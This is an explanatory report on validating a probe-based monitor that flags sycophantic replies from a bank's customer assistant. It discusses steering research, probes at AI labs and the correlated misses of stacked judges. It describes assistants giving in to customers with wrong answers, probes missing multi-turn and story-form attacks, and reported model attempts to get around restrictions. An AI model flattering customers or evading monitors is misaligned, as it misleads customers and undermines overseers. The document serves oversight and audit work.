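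How fast the bank has to correct a wrong answer depends on what the customer is about to do. Repaying a mortgage early usually takes days to arrange, so a correction the next morning may arrive in time. A customer who moves savings during the chat needs the right answer straight away.

Holding replies also affects every other customer. Many assistants display each word as the model writes it, but the bank's monitor averages over the whole reply, so its score would arrive after the customer had read the answer. The bank would have to wait for the score before showing anything, which could add several seconds to every exchange.

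### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect the problem when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as planned. The operation is effective if such people carried it out as planned during the period under audit.

The weekend gap is a design failure, because replies get through even when everyone follows the plan. If the plan required weekend cover but the bank didn't replace a reviewer who was on leave, that would be an operating failure.

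| Part of the control | Evidence of design effectiveness | Evidence of operating effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Validation results on the bank's own replies | Daily records showing that every reply got a valid score from the approved version |
| Alarm | An auditor follows one flagged reply from its score to the customer | Planted sycophantic replies reach a reviewer in time, including at night and weekends |
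| Reviewers | Instructions, access to product terms, enough hours and the authority to change a reply | The time and decision for each flag, with a second person rechecking a sample |
| Protection for the customer | A reason to expect the action to come before the loss | Account records showing that customers got the right terms before they repaid |
| Breakdowns | A plan for when the monitor or the staff are unavailable | Records of outages and rehearsals |

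Validation covers little more than the top row of the middle column. The bank also can't have evidence of operating effectiveness until the control has run, so it should first approve the control for a trial. As with false alarms, a small sample with no failures is weak evidence. Even if staff handled every alarm in a random sample of 60 on time, the true failure rate could be nearly 5%.

The OCC's November framework comes closest to this distinction in its section on assurance. Morrison Foerster summarise assurance as evidence that controls "continue to operate in an effective manner." In their summary, someone who watches a system also needs the "practical ability to intervene." A reviewer who can see alarms but cannot stop a reply would not meet that requirement. The American Banker opinion article on unanswered questions about model risk gives Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal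 audit as examples of controls that existed only on paper.

### What an alarm could trigger

| Action | Delay for the customer | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reply and show a fixed message with the product terms | Almost none | Low | Customers lose some acceptable replies |
| Regenerate the reply | Seconds | Low | The assistant may give in again, in words the monitor misses |
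| Steer the assistant | Almost none | Low to run, high to validate | Steering may make acceptable replies less accurate |
| Hold the reply for human review | Minutes, or hours without night staff | About a minute of staff time per flag | Customers may give up waiting |
| Send the reply and correct it later | None | Review time plus contacting the customer | The customer may already have acted |
| Log the alarm | None | Very low | Customers get no protection unless someone acts on the log |

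Regenerating flagged replies needs no staff, but it helps least in conversations where the assistant gives in most often. Suppose the software regenerates each reply until the monitor raises no alarm. Given the monitor's error rates, 31% of the final replies are sycophantic if the assistant gives in on half of its attempts, and 80% are if it gives in on 90% of them. None of these final replies raised an alarm, so the bank's final log would show no problem.

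### Detecting an error and correcting it

Steering would be the most convenient response because it could correct a reply without staff or delay. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether researchers could use a model's activations to correct its mistakes in medical triage. The models had to identify patient messages that described a hazard needing action, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency.

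A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 messages for the study, and 132 of these described a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of these described a hazard. Three doctors labelled every message.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 0.451. A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, a model built around 33,732 named concepts that researchers can strengthen or weaken. That model detected 51 hazards.

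They then tried to correct the misses in four ways. In the table, the rows for Steerling cover only the messages the doctor wrote.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Turning off random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Setting 20 sparse-autoencoder features to their average in correct detections | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
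| Activation patching at standard strength | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching at five times that strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Steering at standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Steering at ten times that strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Patching and steering were similar here because both added the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards, at neighbouring layers. In the best result, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 56%, with 64 hazards still undetected. The comparison covers only hazards, so it doesn't show whether stronger steering also caused more false alarms on the 256 harmless messages.

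Basu and colleagues describe a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model represents and what it does, but they get it by subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe was right on 96% of messages and the model on 70%. Some of the remaining gap comes from how they scored the model's answers, by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor". A more flexible search, which also recognised advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider, raised the model's sensitivity to 0.729.

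The probe's score may also overstate its ability to detect hazards. Most hazards were in the doctor's messages and most harmless messages came from real patients, so a classifier that recognised only the source would be right 80% of the time. The AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, which suggests that much of the signal was in the wording. A text-only baseline would have helped to test this.

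Despite these problems, the bank can still conclude that good detection doesn't imply good correction. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag cases for human review.

The correction rate was even lower for factual errors. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven small models along a probe's direction at six strengths and corrected none of their wrong answers to trivia questions. This was a harder test than the bank's, because steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned, whereas the bank's assistant has already given the right answer once. They also changed only one layer at one position. Steering attention heads did reduce sycophancy in the tests described earlier, so steering may still work.

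In the five largest models, the probability a model gave to its own answer detected errors better than the probe did. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the AUROC was 0.752 for the answer probability and 0.671 for the probe. The probe, however, could flag a likely error before the model had written anything. That advantage matters less for sycophancy, which Duszenko and colleagues found mostly develops while the model is writing.

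### Probes that companies already use

The most detailed operating figures come from Anthropic, and they concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier:

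final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which a system's verdicts normally don't take effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. The system needed about 40 times less computing than a single large classifier run on all traffic. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious weakness.

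For an auditor, the attacks are evidence of design effectiveness, and the month of traffic shows that the system can run at scale without refusing many requests. Neither shows how many dangerous exchanges the system missed in real use or how many of its flags were correct.

Other disclosures give less detail. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced probes for cyber misuse when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They wrote that the company might block suspicious traffic in real time and that this would cause friction for legitimate researchers, but they gave no alarm or error rates. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a similar two-stage system for cyber misuse for Claude Opus 5, released in July, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language-model classifier checks flagged conversations.

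Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions or access services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A rate like this excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

The error rates that Kramár and colleagues published for Google's Gemini probes come from tests, not live use. The probe they selected missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

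None of these companies reports using a probe in production to detect sycophancy. The figures also leave out much of what an auditor would want, such as how long it took to act on an alarm and how often the system was down. A bank can cite them to show that running a probe on live traffic is practical, but not as evidence that its own control works.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose the bank adds an LLM judge, and the monitor and the judge each miss 20% of sycophantic replies. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 4% get past both. This is right only if the judge is no more likely to miss a reply because the monitor missed it. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ with correlation r, the general formula is:

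both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, that gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. As a result, 120 replies a month get past both controls instead of 40.

Correlations of this size are common among language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) measured them on 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard should have blocked. The misses of four LLM judges were strongly correlated with each other but almost unrelated to the misses of a rule-based check. The study also cites an earlier measurement on seven defences that all depended on one target model.

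Retraining alone does little to make a judge independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had more closely related errors than the average pair of different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

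The last column below applies each correlation to two controls that each have a 20% miss rate. The figures are approximate because the panel and the retrained judges were measured on all errors, not just misses.

| Pair of controls | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check and LLM judge | About 0 | 4% |
| Two LLM judges in the same study, adjusted for unequal miss rates | 0.50 to 0.70 | 12% to 15% |
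| Two defences that depend on one target model | 0.30 to 0.75 | 9% to 16% |
| Two judges from one base model | 0.36 to 0.39 | 10% |
| Two judges in the panel of nine, on average | 0.39 | 10% |

A probe and a judge work differently, but they could still miss the same cases. If the judge labelled the probe's training examples, the probe will have learned some of the judge's mistakes. Both will also perform poorly if nobody supplies the mortgage terms. If the judge comes from the same model family as the assistant, the same argument may persuade both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so a more accurate judge may not be more independent.

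Some conversations are also difficult for most judges. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) put each of 20 prompts to eight classifiers 100 times. When the same prompt was repeated, the classifiers' answers varied almost independently of each other, but across prompts the correlations reached 0.69. Asking a judge the same question several times would therefore remove some random mistakes but wouldn't help much with replies that are hard for most judges.

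Some evidence suggests that a probe and a judge would do better together than two judges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, although all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But these attacks were attempts to obtain dangerous information, and no comparable measurement for sycophancy seems to exist.

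The bank can count the joint misses directly. In the earlier comparison on 100 sycophantic replies, the judge missed 20, the monitor missed 30, and both missed 12. Multiplying the miss rates would have predicted 6 joint misses. The test replies must come from a sample that neither system selected, because a sample selected by either one would leave out the replies that both miss.

### Should supervisors ask about inner workings?

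Some people in banking think supervisors should stop asking how AI models work internally. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting Comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, makes the best-known case for this in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* (2025).

Hsu argues that understanding a conventional model is useful because the bank then knows what to repair. Risk managers can trace a bad valuation to a wrong position or a badly set parameter. Language models don't divide into parts that can be checked this way, and interpretability research can't yet trace their failures at the scale banks need. Supervisors should therefore ask whether a bank can see enough of what a system does to find and fix failures.

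Hsu suggests reading the model's written reasoning, dividing a task into small prompts that staff can check one at a time, and recording each step when several AI agents work together. Hsu concedes that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, that chains of prompts can be brittle and open to attack, and that records of agents' work can be incomplete.

In February 2026 the Bank of England summarised three roundtables it had held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said traditional validation wouldn't be sustainable as generative AI spread, and the summary describes the emphasis on inner workings as not "tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These are the views of firms that would have to pay for validation, and the Bank didn't adopt them as policy.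 The participants also supported the PRA's existing framework, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic.

The case for internal evidence is that a bank may never see the outcome of a sycophantic reply, and outcome tests cover only past traffic. Testing what the monitor responds to can reveal a weakness, such as relying on apologies, before a change in the assistant exposes it.

The triage study partly supports both sides. Activations helped identify hazards that the model's answers missed, but access to the activations led to few corrections, which supports Hsu's point about repair. Basu and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that they do.

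In the bank's case, treating the assistant and the monitor separately resolves much of the disagreement. Supervisors would gain little from asking the bank to explain the assistant's billions of weights, but they can reasonably ask what a monitor with a few thousand weights responds to. The crossed mortgage conversations can show this. Internal evidence would matter more for a trait that people can't label from the text, such as deception.

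Participants in the roundtables also questioned whether a human in the loop remains realistic as AI agents spread. It remains realistic at this bank because one person can read a day's flags, roughly 50 of the month's 1,550 or so, in under an hour.

### A specimen decision

All the results here are invented. The monitor scored an AUROC of 0.84, give or take about 0.03, on 200 sets of crossed mortgage conversations, so it passed the 0.80 threshold. It caught 56% of sycophantic replies at a false positive rate of 1%, and wrongly flagged about 10% of justified corrections. The monitor has not yet run with live customers.

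| Proposed use | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose replies for staff to read and correct by the next working day | Approved | Staff find far more sycophantic replies in the same time |
| Hold flagged replies about early repayment while reviewers are on duty | Approved for a three-month trial | The bank has no evidence of operating effectiveness |
| Stop reading random replies | Refused | The monitor misses about 440 sycophantic replies a month |
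| Let the assistant discuss a new product because the monitor is running | Refused | Nobody has tested the monitor on that product |
| Regenerate replies or steer the assistant automatically | Refused | Neither response has passed validation |
| Report the number of alarms to the board as the number of sycophantic replies | Refused | Most alarms are false, and many sycophantic replies raise none |

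The first approval is justified because the monitor, though too weak to replace the reviewers, can help them find about six times as many sycophantic replies in the same time. Before the bank had a monitor, staff spent 167 hours a month reading 10,000 random replies and could expect to find 100 sycophantic ones. If they read the 1,550 flagged replies and 8,450 random ones from the rest, they can find about 600 in the same number of hours.

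The approval has these conditions:

- Staff keep reading at least 8,000 random replies a month, chosen without using the monitor's scores.
- If nobody has read a held reply after ten minutes, the customer gets a fixed message with the mortgage terms and the offer of a call. The software never releases the reply unread.
- The bank plants 20 sycophantic replies a month in test accounts, at different times of the reviewers' shifts, and records whether staff stop each one in time.
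- The supplier gives notice of updates, and the bank suspends the monitor whenever one of the agreed triggers requires it.
- The validator can withdraw the approval at any time, and it expires after six months.

The bank also needs compensating controls, which reduce the risk left by a weak control. One is a rule that compares any statement about an early-repayment charge with the customer's account record. The rule will miss statements that are worded unusually, but its mistakes should be mostly unrelated to those of the monitor or a judge.

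The other is to show the exact charge on the repayment quote and make the customer confirm it before taking any payment. This works whatever the assistant said and whether or not anyone noticed, so it probably protects customers from unexpected charges better than the monitor does. It won't help a customer who has already promised the money elsewhere because the assistant said repayment was free.

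About 400 sycophantic replies a month will go uncorrected even if reviewers recognise every one they read. The written decision should include that number, and the head of customer assistant development should sign to accept it.
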